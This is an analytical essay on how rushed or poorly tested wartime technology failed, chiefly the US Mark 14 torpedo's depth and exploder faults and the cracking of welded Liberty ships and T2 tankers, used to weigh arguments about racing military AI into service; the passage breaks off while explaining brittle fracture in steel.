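# Reliability failures and accidents from rushed wartime technology, and what they suggest about AI

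## The claim about rushed technology, and how to test it

Armed forces under pressure have often put equipment into use before they had tested it properly or understood how it would behave. Well-known cases include the American Mark 14 torpedo of the Second World War, the welded merchant ships whose hulls cracked at sea, the German V-2 missile, and the Patriot air defence system, whose crews shot down friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Engineers and official investigators have long studied such failures to learn about design and testing. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have discussed them too, because armed forces are now issuing AI to their units and their leaders often describe this as a race.

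The claim linking the old cases to AI is that a state that fears defeat adopts new technology faster than it can make that technology safe, so a race to put AI to military use will cause accidents that a more patient programme would have avoided. *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, made an early, related claim that anyone who adopts complex, opaque, novel and interactive technologies should expect accidents and sabotage. That warning is about the technology itself, and Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) added the role of competitors.

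Scharre does not think there is an AI arms race. Scholars usually reserve that term for abnormal growth in military strength or spending, and he found no such growth. One estimate put American defence research on AI at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of the Pentagon's budget. (In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he gave roughly 1 percent and spoke of an "adoption competition".) He worries about how people act when they believe they are in a race. Each side suspects the other will field AI first, cuts back on testing to get there sooner, and ends up with systems prone to accidents. He calls this a "race to the bottom" on safety and thinks it could become particularly acute in wartime.

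Several steps in that chain might not hold. Fear of losing might make an army more careful, since a weapon that doesn't work is useless, and Scharre grants that armed forces have strong reasons to want robust equipment. They also generally develop weapons slowly. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to get from conception to its first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight, so even a slow programme can skip an important check.

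Other writers have extended the argument from weapons to regulation. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) coins the phrase "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country can make itself secure by dropping whatever safeguards slow its AI industry. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) warns that officials may lower the standard of acceptable risk to get foundation models, the large general-purpose AI models that governments now want for defence work. Politicians do reason this way. According to a Lawfare article, when Senator Ted Cruz announced a Senate hearing in May 2025, he said that America would beat China by out-innovating it, not by burdening American developers. Most of the evidence on whether such reasoning leads to accidents has to come from older technology.

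### Slow diffusion, and the military exception

The claim would be much weaker if AI spread slowly wherever mistakes are dangerous. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that it does. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and they distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products, and getting people and firms to adopt those products. In their view, methods may improve very fast, but adoption on a scale that changes an economy, which they call diffusion, takes decades because organisations have to rearrange their work around the new tool.

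Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence concerns decisions with serious consequences. They had compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour or outcomes, such as the risk of crime or of child maltreatment, and found that most still rely on statistical techniques that are decades old. One reason is that complex models are hard to test. The health-records company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis that looked accurate in the company's internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so during validation the model was in effect partly detecting cases that physicians had already identified. From such cases Narayanan and Kapoor infer "extremely strong safety-related speed limits in highly consequential tasks", limits that regulators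 often enforce. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they answer a critic who accepts that the economic picture so far fits a normal technology, but thinks that AI's risks in areas such as cyberattacks and biology are of a different order.

They also doubt that countries will race each other into accidents. A country that uses AI carelessly suffers most of the resulting accidents at home, so carelessness brings it no obvious advantage. They point out that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power plants, where the harm from an accident falls close to the plant and public backlash badly hobbled the industry in many countries.

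None of this covers armed forces, the case on which the claim about rushed technology rests. "We explicitly exclude military AI from our analysis", they write, because it involves classified capabilities and "unique dynamics that require a deeper analysis".

In *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (2026), Scott Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military Academy at West Point, argues that each of the constraints that slow civilian adoption of AI is weaker in the military. Doctors avoid unproven tools because they could be sued, but commanders gain from even a marginal edge over the enemy. The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy ranks moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". A firm pays for its own bad purchases, whereas taxpayers pay for the Pentagon's. Judges notice when a chatbot invents a legal citation, but secrecy hides most military errors from people who might catch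 them. Sullivan's strongest example is "Test in Ukraine", a Ukrainian programme that lets foreign firms try out weapons in combat. The firms get feedback almost immediately, while Ukrainian soldiers and civilians suffer the consequences of any failures.

Sullivan argues from incentives and a handful of examples. He does not measure how fast any armed force has adopted anything, and the secrecy he describes makes it hard for others to do so. Five years earlier, Scharre thought that armed forces lagged behind private firms in information technology and would probably continue to. Both views can be right, because an army can start late and then cut corners. The real disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor seems to be about delay. A hospital that waits another year for a better tool loses something, but nobody is trying to exploit the wait. In a war, an enemy is trying to exploit it, so waiting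 also harms one's own side. The argument that accidents harm one's own side therefore no longer settles whether to wait.

### Haste, neglect and unforeseen use

People who say that equipment was rushed may mean different things, and the remedy depends on which is true.

They may mean haste in wartime, when officials know a check is needed and want to do it, but drop it because the enemy won't wait. The sign of this is a test that somebody planned and then cancelled or cut short.

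Often, though, war reveals a fault that dates from peacetime, when there was plenty of time to catch it but money was short or the people in charge were already sure that the equipment worked. Something like this may be happening with AI. Scharre cites a 2019 RAND Corporation assessment, ordered by Congress, that found the Defense Department's methods of testing AI "nowhere close" to ensuring its performance and safety. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software in military accidents, cites a study of military aviation mishaps that traced 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant decisions to the concept stage, long before any unit receives the equipment. The article blames a style of procurement in which contractors write the requirements first and hear from the soldiers who will use the system only at the end, when a redesign costs too much.

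Some failures happen when a system is used outside the conditions its designers had in mind. In 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, after a Patriot battery failed to intercept it. Long continuous running had made the battery's timing inaccurate, and the system's specialists had not believed that crews would run the computer for so long without a restart. More of the same tests would not have caught this. But the case doesn't fit only that category, because the specialists already knew of the timing error and had written a correction that nobody had given priority.

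A longer schedule can prevent failures caused by wartime haste. It does nothing for an organisation that had twenty years to test its equipment and chose not to, and it does little about unforeseen use. The best protection against unforeseen use is probably to watch equipment closely in service and fix problems quickly. The lesson for racing AI into use therefore depends on which kind of failure the old cases were. If most came from peacetime neglect, they are poor evidence that racing is the danger.

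Two older theories imply that haste is a side issue. According to the theory of normal accidents, accidents are inevitable in systems that are both very complex and tightly coupled, so that a small mishap spreads before anyone can stop it. If that is right, the claim is wrong to call the accidents "avoidable", and patience can at most delay them. Scholars of high reliability organisations answer that some institutions handle dangerous technology with excellent safety records, such as the US Navy with its nuclear aircraft carriers and submarines. They credit habits such as deferring to experienced operators and learning from failures. *Machine Failing* faults both schools for beginning their analysis only after a technology is fielded. That criticism seems fair, but it doesn't refute the theory of normal accidents, since a system can be badly designed and also too complex for anyone to make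 it safe.

### Four questions for every case

These distinctions are easier to apply to a particular failure by way of four questions.

1. What did nobody test, and why? Two kinds of trial matter most. In an operational test, ordinary users try the equipment in conditions close to those of war. In a live-fire test, they use a real warhead against a real target. If someone planned such a trial and cancelled it to meet a date, haste is the likely culprit; if no one ever planned it, haste probably isn't.
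2. How did people find the fault? Sometimes a test finds it, sometimes users complain for months, and sometimes a disaster settles the matter. A long gap between the first complaint and the official admission points to an organisation that did not want to know.
3. How long did the repair take? Engineers call a repair or design change to equipment already in service a retrofit. Early fielding is much easier to defend if the retrofit takes weeks than if it takes years.
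4. What did the failures cost, compared with delay? One can write this comparison as a formula, but the hard part is the estimate of delay. Without the new equipment, units would have gone on using the old, which also fails and may also get people killed.

The same questions apply to the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that tilts its rotors to fly like either a helicopter or an aeroplane, which was rushed without the pressure of a major war. It crashed four times during development and killed 30 American service members. According to a Government Accountability Office investigation that Scharre cites, the programme planned 103 tests of vortex ring state, in which a descending rotor sinks into its own disturbed air and loses lift, but flew only 33 of them. The reason was schedule pressure, which leads people to skip or shorten checks to meet a date. The programme's manager said that "meeting a funding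 deadline was more important" than doing all the testing they could. In April 2000, vortex ring state brought down an aircraft and killed 19 people. Delay would have cost the programme some money and perhaps its funding, which is a weak excuse compared with that of a country fighting for survival.

### Why a count of failures is not enough

Suppose that an air force loses 10 aircraft to accidents in 50,000 flying hours in the last year of peace, and 60 in 400,000 hours in the first year of war. Losses rose sixfold, but the accident rate fell from 20 per 100,000 hours to 15. The hours flown are the exposure, meaning the number of uses, flying hours or voyages in which a failure could have occurred. Without knowing the exposure, nobody can tell whether an aircraft has more accidents because it is more dangerous or because it flies more. Exposure is also needed to calculate reliability, the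 share of uses or operating hours in which equipment does what it was built to do.

It is easy to make the same mistake with real statistics. Scharre reports that accidents accounted for nearly 32 percent of all deaths among American service members from 2006 to 2020, but for 19 percent of deaths in Iraq and 16 percent in Afghanistan. The share falls when the enemy kills more people, even if the number of accidental deaths stays the same, so the lower figures don't show that soldiers were safer from accidents in those wars.

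New equipment has had hardly any use yet, and a short run of successful trials proves rather little about its reliability. A weapon that fails one time in seven will still get through twenty trials without a failure nearly 5 percent of the time. Scharre writes that nobody at the Pentagon had weighed 30 deaths against the value of the V-22 and accepted them, because nobody knew how many people would die. He adds that organisations under pressure may misjudge their own risks, a habit that sociologists have blamed for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

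The exposure problem also arises for whole programmes, where it is harder to fix. Writers remember the Mark 14 and the Patriot because something went wrong with them, while equipment that was rushed into service and worked prompts no inquiry and seldom gets a book. Five notorious failures could have come from ten rushed systems or five hundred, so a list of famous failures, however long, can't show how often haste ends badly. Nor can it show that patient programmes do better, unless someone also counts the failures among those. *Machine Failing* partly addresses this by setting three accidents beside a success, the software that helped run the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, which its programmers upgraded during the airlift. That case is a reminder that making changes quickly is different from skipping checks, but one hand-picked success doesn't give a failure rate either.

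Secrecy biases the record in the opposite direction, because some failures of rushed equipment must have stayed in classified files. If Sullivan is right about how little outsiders can learn about military AI, this will be a bigger problem for AI than it was for torpedoes. We can't tell from the famous cases alone whether they overstate or understate the danger of haste.

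## The Mark 14 torpedo, 1922 to 1943

When the United States went to war with Japan in December 1941, its Mark 14 submarine torpedo had three separate faults. It ran about 10 feet deeper than its crew set it to run. Its magnetic exploder often fired too soon. Its contact exploder tended to fail when the torpedo hit a ship squarely, which is the hit every captain hopes for. The Navy took 21 months to find and fix all three. The Bureau of Ordnance, the Navy office responsible for weapons, had started work on the magnetic exploder in June 1922, so the torpedo was not rushed into war. *Torpedoes*, a chapter on ibiblio from the Bureau's own history of the war by Buford Rowland and William Boyd, is hard on the Bureau, though a few of its dates and figures are wrong.

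### How the torpedo was meant to work

The Mark 14 was about 21 feet long and weighed around one and a half tons. Compressed air pushed it out of the submarine's tube, then burning alcohol turned a spray of water into steam, which drove the turbines. A gyroscope kept it on course. It could run 4,500 yards at 46 knots or 9,000 yards at 31.5 knots. Captains seldom chose the lower speed, because it gave the target more time to turn away.

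Water pressure rises with depth, so the torpedo controlled its depth with a hydrostat, a device that responds to pressure. If the pressure at the hydrostat was too low for the depth the crew had set, the mechanism moved the horizontal rudders to make the torpedo dive. If the pressure was too high, the torpedo climbed.

The Mark 14's new feature was the Mark 6 exploder, which was designed to detonate the torpedo beneath a ship. Older exploders fired when the torpedo struck a ship's side, and after the First World War navies protected their large warships against this with thicker armour and with "blisters", outer compartments that absorb the explosion. An explosion a few feet beneath the keel avoids these defences and can break a ship in two. Frank Blazich of the Smithsonian's National Museum of American History describes the mechanism in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute. Water rushing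 past the torpedo spun a small impeller, which drove a generator. A steel ship distorts the earth's magnetic field, and as the torpedo moved through the distortion, the changing field produced a small voltage in a coil. That voltage triggered a thyratron, an electronic tube that works as a switch, which sent current to a solenoid. The solenoid released a spring that drove two firing pins into a percussion cap.

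The exploder used the same pins for an ordinary hit, when the jolt of the collision knocked a metal ring out of place, which released the spring. To protect the submarine, the exploder armed only after the torpedo had travelled about 450 yards.

It is doubtful that submarines needed the magnetic feature at all. Matthews (2011) points out in *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study* that the Navy originally meant its submarines to accompany the battle fleet and attack battleships. Once new carriers and battleships became too fast for submarines to keep up with, the main targets were merchant ships, which are fairly fragile, but the Navy never revised the requirement.

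### What the Navy tested before the war

Many accounts, including Defense Media Network's *The Mark 14 Torpedo Scandal*, say there were no live-fire tests. Matthews reports two live shots, one of which failed, but the two claims are about different things.

On 26 May 1926, off Newport, Rhode Island, staff of the Naval Torpedo Station fired two torpedoes at the hulk of an obsolete submarine, L-8. According to Blazich, the first passed under the hulk and did not explode, and the second exploded beneath the keel and broke the boat in two. These were older Mark 10 torpedoes with an experimental version of the magnetic exploder. So the exploder did get a live-fire test, a very small one, several years before anyone designed the Mark 14. The torpedo that submarines took to war got none. Cox (2017), in *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*, writes as director of the Navy's history command that the Navy never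 tried a production torpedo against an actual target before the war, and the L-8 shots do not contradict him. A caption in the Naval Historical Center's *Magnetic Torpedo Exploder Test* (2006) calls the sinking of L-8 the only destructive test in 19 years of pre-war work on magnetic exploders. (Rowland and Boyd say that the first shot sank her, but an article for the Naval Submarine League describes official photographs of both shots, and in one of them the torpedo merely runs underneath.)

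At 95 percent confidence, one success in two shots is compatible with a true reliability of anywhere from about 1 percent to about 99 percent. The Bureau regarded the result as a triumph and stopped testing, apparently because each further shot would have used up an expensive torpedo and a ship.

Other testing continued for years. Newport fired torpedoes on its range with exercise heads, which carried liquid instead of explosive, and Cox says that an upward-looking camera replaced the magnetic sensor. Testers counted a success if the camera showed that the torpedo had passed under the target. Nearly all the trials took place at one magnetic latitude, which turned out to matter. In 1939, Newport reported that exploders were firing early for no known reason. The Bureau sent a physicist, who found four causes in about a week and reported that the station's engineers were not using proper tests.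 The Bureau ordered corrections, but they did not go far enough.

### Running too deep

In the first weeks of the war, American submarines tried to stop the Japanese invasion of Luzon, in the Philippines. Matthews counts 45 attacks with at least 96 torpedoes, which sank three ships. *Damn the torpedoes* (2017), a dissertation that draws on patrol reports, argues that the submarines failed even to slow the landings because their torpedoes were defective. Bad aim must have caused some of the misses, though nobody can now say how many. But captains with easy shots kept reporting that their torpedoes had run under the target.

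The designers of the Mark 14's depth gear had moved the hydrostat, which measures water pressure, from near the front of the torpedo to the tail, close to the rudders, where they had more room. Water flowing past a torpedo presses on it unevenly. At the nose, the pressure exceeds the still-water value by an amount proportional to the square of the speed. F. J. Milford's history of American torpedoes, published in the Naval Submarine League's journal in 1996, puts the excess at the equivalent of 39 feet of seawater at 30 knots and 88 feet at 45 knots. Further back, the pressure falls below the still-water value, markedly so on the tapering tail. The hydrostat there measured too low a pressure, so the mechanism steered the torpedo down until the measured pressure matched the setting, by which point the torpedo was too deep. At 45 knots, a shortfall equal to roughly a tenth of the excess at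 the nose is enough for a 10-foot error.

Newport checked the depth of its torpedoes with a recorder that also worked by water pressure. The recorder sat in the exercise head, where the flow happened to lower the pressure by almost the same amount as at the depth gear in the tail, so both gave nearly the same wrong depth. Calibrating the recorder in a tank could not reveal the error, which exists only when water is moving past. The station occasionally fired a torpedo through a net, where the hole shows the true depth. But nets hang crookedly in a current, and when the net and recorder readings differed, the staff believed the recorder.

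The exercise head was another source of error. A torpedo with a live warhead is heavier than the water it displaces, but a practice torpedo has to float at the end of its run for recovery. The exercise head therefore held liquid that the torpedo expelled when the run ended. For years the exercise head behaved much like the warhead it replaced. Then the Bureau put more explosive into the warhead without changing the exercise head, so in war the torpedo was heavier, especially at the nose, and ran deeper than it had on the range. Rowland and Boyd connect this with an increase in the charge from 507 pounds of TNT to 668 pounds of Torpex, a stronger explosive. But Torpex can't explain the early failures, since NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, dates it to the autumn of 1942, after the fleet had found the fault.

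Fleet exercises could have caught the error but didn't, because crews set practice torpedoes to pass beneath the target, to avoid damaging either, and nobody measured how far beneath they went. The best clue came in 1938, when half of one destroyer command's torpedoes failed in battle practice off Coronado, California. Many came up with mud on their heads from hitting the bottom, 90 feet down. The officer the Bureau sent to investigate gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance and rough handling.

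By October 1941 Newport had results suggesting that the Mark 14 ran four feet too deep. The Bureau did not tell the submarine force as a whole until the end of April 1942, and the actual error was much larger. Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded the submarines based in Western Australia, measured the depth himself without the Bureau's approval. On 20 June 1942 his men hung a fishing net at Albany, and the submarine Skipjack fired a torpedo at it from about 850 yards. They had set the torpedo for 10 feet, and it cut the net at 25. The next day two more ran 8 and 11 feet deeper than set. According to HistoryNet, Lockwood's men had filled the exercise head with a calcium chloride solution to match the weight of a warhead. The Bureau still objected that they had trimmed the torpedo badly, so Lockwood ran the test again, with the same result. Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy,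 then ordered the Bureau to investigate, and on 1 August 1942 it conceded an error of 10 feet.

Lockwood's tests needed only a net and a few torpedoes to show that the Mark 14 ran too deep. Cox writes that submarines in the Pacific had by then fired more than 800 torpedoes in combat, about a year's production. As an immediate remedy, crews could simply set the torpedo 10 feet shallower. The proper retrofit moved the pressure port inside the flooded middle section, where the water is nearly still. Milford dates its introduction to the second half of 1943.

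### Firing too early

While torpedoes ran deep, few people had reason to suspect the magnetic exploder. Early in 1942 the Bureau had advised captains to aim 10 feet below the enemy's keel. Because of the undiscovered depth error, those torpedoes passed 20 feet below, where the exploder might not fire and an explosion would do little harm. Occasionally a torpedo set to hit a ship's side ran underneath instead, and the magnetic exploder fired and damaged the ship. Such successes made it hard to tell what was wrong.

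When crews began to set their torpedoes shallower, more of them exploded before reaching the target. Part of the reason was the earth's magnetic field, which is horizontal at the magnetic equator and vertical at the magnetic poles. The coil in the Mark 6 responded to how fast the horizontal part of the field changed. Milford explains that where the earth's field is steep, this change is strong and peaks almost directly under the keel, where the torpedo should explode. Where the field is nearly flat, the change is weaker and peaks farther from that point. The field dips at about 60 degrees at Newport, but much of the submarine war took place far nearer the magnetic equator.

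A torpedo running shallower than the ship's keel met the ship's magnetic field from the side and could explode some 50 feet short of the hull. Waves sometimes triggered the exploder too, as did surges in the torpedo's engine. Through a periscope, the column of water from an early explosion looks just like a hit if it is in line with the ship, and more than one captain reported sinking a ship that had sailed on undamaged. Submariners thought that about 10 percent of their torpedoes exploded early, while the Bureau of Ordnance estimated from combat reports that no more than 2 percent did. The Bureau's figure deserves less trust, because a captain who mistook an early explosion for a hit would have reported a hit. Lockwood, by then in command of the Pacific Fleet's submarines at Pearl Harbor, also had evidence from decoded Japanese radio messages that mentioned premature explosions.

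The Mark 14's worst day was probably 9 April 1943, when the submarine Tunny fired ten torpedoes from close range at three Japanese aircraft carriers. By Cox's account, seven would have hit if they had not exploded early. One carrier suffered light damage.

An article for the Naval Submarine League on the repair of the Mark 14 follows the letters that went back and forth that spring. On 27 April the Bureau acknowledged that the exploder might fire early at depth settings of 12 feet or less, and recommended contact shots instead. In early May it proposed lengthening the arming run from 450 to 700 yards, under a list of other conditions. King refused, and agreed with Lockwood that the Mark 6 should go. On 24 June 1943 Admiral Chester Nimitz, commander of the Pacific Fleet, ordered his submarines and destroyers to disconnect the magnetic feature. The Bureau asked him why the next day, and he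 answered that it was ineffective and that captains could not realistically choose the conditions the Bureau wanted. (Rowland and Boyd put the order on 24 July, which can't be right if the Bureau was querying it in June.)

Submarines in the southwest Pacific were outside Nimitz's command. Their admiral, Ralph Christie, had helped to develop the magnetic exploder at Newport, and he kept it in use until March 1944. In September 1943 one of his captains called it "a really useless mechanism" in a patrol report. Rowland and Boyd say that Christie was also dissatisfied with the exploder but feared that nobody would ever improve it if everyone switched it off.

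### Failing on a square hit

Without the magnetic feature, the torpedo depended on its contact exploder, and captains now heard torpedoes strike hulls and saw nothing happen. On 24 July 1943 the submarine Tinosa, under Lieutenant Commander Dan Daspit, caught the Tonan Maru No. 3, which at over 19,000 tons was one of the largest tankers afloat. Daspit fired four torpedoes at the moving ship, and two exploded. Soon she stopped, and he began firing single shots from the side with time to aim. In his patrol report, quoted by the Submarine Force Museum, he recorded hit after hit with no apparent effect. The eleventh torpedo hit the ship, turned and jumped clear of the water. "I find it hard to convince myself that I saw this," he wrote. He fired fifteen torpedoes in all and kept the sixteenth for inspection. Accounts disagree on the number of duds, but at least eight torpedoes hit without exploding,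 and Defense Media Network counts eleven.

These torpedoes shared a fault, and the steady shots at a stopped target triggered it every time, so firing more of them did not help. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, meaning that one fault makes many copies of a system fail in the same way. If each torpedo had instead had an independent one-in-ten chance of failing, eight duds in a row would happen once in a hundred million such attacks.

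Inspection showed nothing wrong with the sixteenth torpedo, so Lockwood ordered more tests. On 31 August 1943 his men fired live torpedoes at the underwater cliffs of the Hawaiian island of Kahoolawe. Accounts differ on whether they fired two or three, but all report one dud, which a diver helped recover. When technicians took it apart, they found that the exploder had released the firing pin, but the pin had not struck the cap hard enough.

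They then filled ten warheads with concrete instead of explosive, fitted them with real exploders, and dropped them 90 feet onto a steel plate. Seven of the ten failed. An object that falls 90 feet lands at about 45 knots, very close to the torpedo's top speed. (Rowland and Boyd give 900 feet, surely a misprint, since that would mean an impact at over 140 knots.) When the men tilted the plate so that the warhead struck a glancing blow, the exploder worked every time. Over the same weeks, the Bureau fired torpedoes at armour plates in Chesapeake Bay and found the same thing.

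The fault came mainly from the torpedo's speed. Kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, so a torpedo at 46 knots hits with (46/30)², or about 2.35 times, the energy of the same torpedo at 30 knots. If it stops in the same short distance, the force on everything inside it rises by the same factor. The contact mechanism of the Mark 6 came from an older exploder that had worked well in a torpedo running at 33.5 knots, and Milford calculates that increasing the speed to 46.3 knots nearly doubled the forces.

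The firing pins moved at right angles to the torpedo's path, so as the torpedo stopped, its deceleration pressed the pin assembly against the guides it had to slide along. In a square hit the deceleration reached about 500 times the force of gravity and caused about 190 pounds of friction on the guides, more than the spring could overcome in time. Sometimes the guides also bent. Blazich describes a fired Mark 6 in the Smithsonian's collection with visibly distorted guide rods. In a glancing hit the torpedo stopped less abruptly and the pin could slide all the way, which is probably why Tinosa's first two hits worked.

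Friction was proportional to the weight of the moving parts, so Lockwood's workshops made lighter parts out of aluminium alloy. The submarine Barb left Pearl Harbor with 20 modified torpedoes on 30 September 1943, about a month after the cliff firings, and by mid-October every boat leaving the base had them. The Bureau adopted the lighter pin and added a stronger spring.

In the late 1930s the Newport station had already tested the firing pin, found too much friction and strengthened the spring. Torpedo speeds then went up again, and nobody repeated the test.

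### Thrift, secrecy and a single supplier

In the terms of the previous section, this was peacetime neglect. The Mark 14 had no live-fire trial because nobody planned one in the fifteen years after L-8, not because someone cancelled one to meet a deadline.

Tight budgets partly explain the Mark 14's failures. A torpedo cost about $10,000, which Milford compares with the price of a fighter aircraft without its engine, and the whole Navy's budget was less than $350 million a year through the 1920s and early 1930s. Practices that saved torpedoes, such as fitting a floating head and setting shots to pass under the target, also hid their faults. But money can't explain everything, because according to Rowland and Boyd, budget cuts hurt the magnetic exploder less than other weapons.

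Secrecy did more harm with the magnetic exploder. The Bureau issued the fleet a dummy exploder without the magnetic parts and told hardly anyone that the real one existed. Crews first received the real one in the summer of 1941, in small numbers, and at first only commanding officers and torpedo officers could learn how it worked. The fleet habitually fired under its targets in practice, which would have tested the magnetic exploder many times at no extra cost if the torpedoes had carried one. Britain, Germany and Italy had their own magnetic exploders before the war.

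From 1923, Newport was also the only place that made torpedoes, and New England politicians protected its monopoly. NavWeaps says that attempts to reopen a second station at Alexandria, Virginia, failed for 11 years before succeeding in July 1941. Hackaday's *The Mark 14 Torpedo* (2020) reports that in 1937 Newport had 3,000 workers on three shifts and made one and a half torpedoes a day. In 1942, submarines in the Pacific fired nearly four a day. Because of the monopoly, no outside engineer examined the design. The Navy was just as short of money and almost as secretive when it developed radar, but it shared everything with the Army and Bell Telephone Laboratories in 1937 and with the Radio Corporation of America a year later. The Bureau itself brought in private firms to design its gunnery computers.

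Other navies' experience complicates this explanation. The Germans entered the war with almost the same set of faults, and changes in latitude also affected the British magnetic exploder. Newport's monopoly can't have caused those faults. Testing against real ships seems to have mattered more. The Japanese worked on their oxygen-fuelled Type 93 torpedo from the early 1920s until 1935, fired it at target ships many times, and had a reliable weapon, though its large warhead and contact exploder also made reliability easier to achieve. The British dropped their magnetic exploder quickly once it failed, while the Americans kept theirs in use for 18 months of war.

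Some of that delay was nobody's fault, because each defect hid the next and the evidence from sea was contradictory. In mid-1943 the fleet's own figures showed nine contact failures in more than 1,800 shots. But the Bureau could have found the contact fault without combat by dropping a warhead on a steel plate, a test that requires no depth gear or magnetic coil. It could have done this before the war, or in January 1942, when it instead sent a team to Pearl Harbor that blamed the crews. Milford thinks the scandal was this refusal to check, since faults in a new weapon are normal. The 2010s defence of the Bureau in the Naval Submarine League's journal, written by someone whose father had worked on wartime exploders, points to the better exploders the Bureau had in service by October 1944. They were real improvements, but they came a year after the fleet had solved the problem itself.

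Well into the second year of the war, Rear Admiral William Blandy, the Bureau's chief, wrote to Newport that much of the work then under way "could and should have been accomplished years ago". He ordered that the Navy never again adopt a torpedo device as standard until it had been tested in conditions as close as possible to battle.

Haste did spoil one torpedo of this family, the Mark 15, which was the destroyers' version. The Bureau chose a new plant at Forest Park, Illinois, to make it, and the plant had to start production without complete drawings because much of the method existed only in the memories and notebooks of Newport's foremen. Its first torpedoes, in 1943, ran too deep. Cadmium was scarce, so the plant lined the water compartments with zinc, which corroded and clogged the strainers, causing engines to fail. The Bureau had to recall the torpedoes and replate them in the last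 months of the war. This probably did the Navy little harm, since nearly 9,000 of the 11,000 or so Mark 15s it bought were still in storage when Japan surrendered.

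## Welded merchant ships that cracked, 1941 to 1947

Unlike the Mark 14, America's merchant ships in the Second World War were built in a rush. Companies built the shipyards and the ships at the same time. Their workers were inexperienced, and welding was still fairly new to shipbuilding. About one ship in five later cracked, and a few broke in half. Haste contributed, but the steel that cracked had passed every test required at the time, and a builder in no hurry would probably have bought the same steel.

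### From rivets to welds

In the last four months of 1939, German forces sank more than 215 merchant ships. Bourneuf's history *Workhorse of the Fleet* (1990) describes how British yards filled up with orders and a British mission went to America in the autumn of 1940 to buy 60 simple cargo steamers. American yards were poorly prepared to build them. They had completed only 71 merchant ships between 1930 and 1937, according to an engineering case study from UNC Charlotte. The number of American yards able to build ocean-going ships rose from 10 in 1937 to 40 by the end of 1941, according to the U.S. Maritime Commission's *Report to Congress 1945* (1945).

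The Commission's Emergency Shipbuilding Program turned the British plans into the Liberty ship. American yards built 2,710 of them, along with several hundred T2 tankers and Victory cargo ships. The planners took a risk with the hull but were cautious about the engine. They chose a nearly obsolete steam engine because firms with no marine experience could make its parts and new crews could learn it quickly.

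A riveted hull consists of separate plates that overlap at the edges. Workers join them by hammering hot steel pins, called rivets, through matching holes. Welders instead melt the edges together with added metal, so that two plates become one. Welding saves the weight of the overlaps, but it helped more by changing how yards organised the work. A yard's output depends on how long each ship occupies a building berth, and welding let crews make large sections elsewhere, in positions that suited automatic machines, and then lift them onto the berth by crane.

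The Robert E. Peary is the extreme example. In November 1942 a yard at Richmond, California, launched her less than five days after laying her keel. She contained about 250,000 parts, but cranes had to lift only 97 assembled units onto the berth. Welders had finished 152,000 feet of welding before the keel went down and had about 58,000 feet left to do. (She still had 23,045 rivets.) This was a publicity stunt. Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, a working paper by the economist Peter Thompson, gives more typical figures from government records for the four largest yards:

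| Yard | Days to build first Liberty ship | Days to build last | Labour hours, first | Labour hours, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calship, Los Angeles | 273 | 48 | 1,735,000 | 475,000 |
| Richmond No. 2, California | 159 | 27 | 1,164,000 | 352,000 |
| Bethlehem-Fairfield, Baltimore | 244 | 40 | 1,199,000 | 465,000 |
| Oregon, Portland | 253 | 25 | 1,058,000 | 530,000 |

A 1952 Coast Guard inquiry, quoted in IMarEST's *The T2 tanker*, called welding "the only means of rapidly building enough ships". That seems right, though the table suggests that much of the gain came after a yard's first ships, when welding was already in use.

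### The Schenectady

The Schenectady, a T2 tanker rather than a Liberty ship, made the cracks famous. It was the first ship that Henry Kaiser's company built at its Swan Island yard in Portland, Oregon. On the night of 16 January 1943, a few days after its sea trials, it split amidships in still water at the fitting-out dock, with a bang that people heard a mile away. The air was about −3°C and the water about 4°C.

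TWI's *Schenectady T2 tanker*, a case history from a British welding research organisation, traces the fracture through the deck, sides, lengthwise bulkheads and bottom girders. Only the bottom plating held, and the ship hinged on it. Ballast in her bow and stern made the ends drop and the middle rise clear of the water, which kept her from flooding. The yard repaired her, and she went into service.

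Investigators calculated that the average tension in the ship's deck was 68 newtons per square millimetre, less than a third of the stress that permanently stretches ordinary ship steel. They found a defective weld where the shape of the structure concentrated the stress. The ship was in harbour on a calm night, and one bad weld should not have been enough to crack the hull.

There had been earlier warnings. In February 1942 a welder working on the Ocean Justice, one of the ships for Britain, saw cracks run through the steel on a cold morning, and the damage delayed her launch by two months. *US built merchant ship structural failures* (Sinclair, 2008), a summary of part of Peter Elphick's book *Liberty*, says that major cracks were reported on about a dozen more ships between 10 November 1942 and 12 January 1943. Then in March 1943 the Esso Manhattan, another T2, broke in two in a moderate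 sea at the entrance to New York harbour, while crews in two escorting airships took photographs.

### How a hull breaks

Warm steel is ductile. Under too much load it stretches and thins before it tears, which absorbs a lot of energy. In cold steel the layers of atoms slide past one another less easily, and below the transition temperature the metal splits with hardly any stretching. Engineers measure the change with the Charpy test, in which a heavy pendulum breaks a small notched bar. The less energy the bar absorbs, the higher the pendulum swings afterwards. A steel that absorbs a lot of energy on a warm day may absorb very little near freezing.

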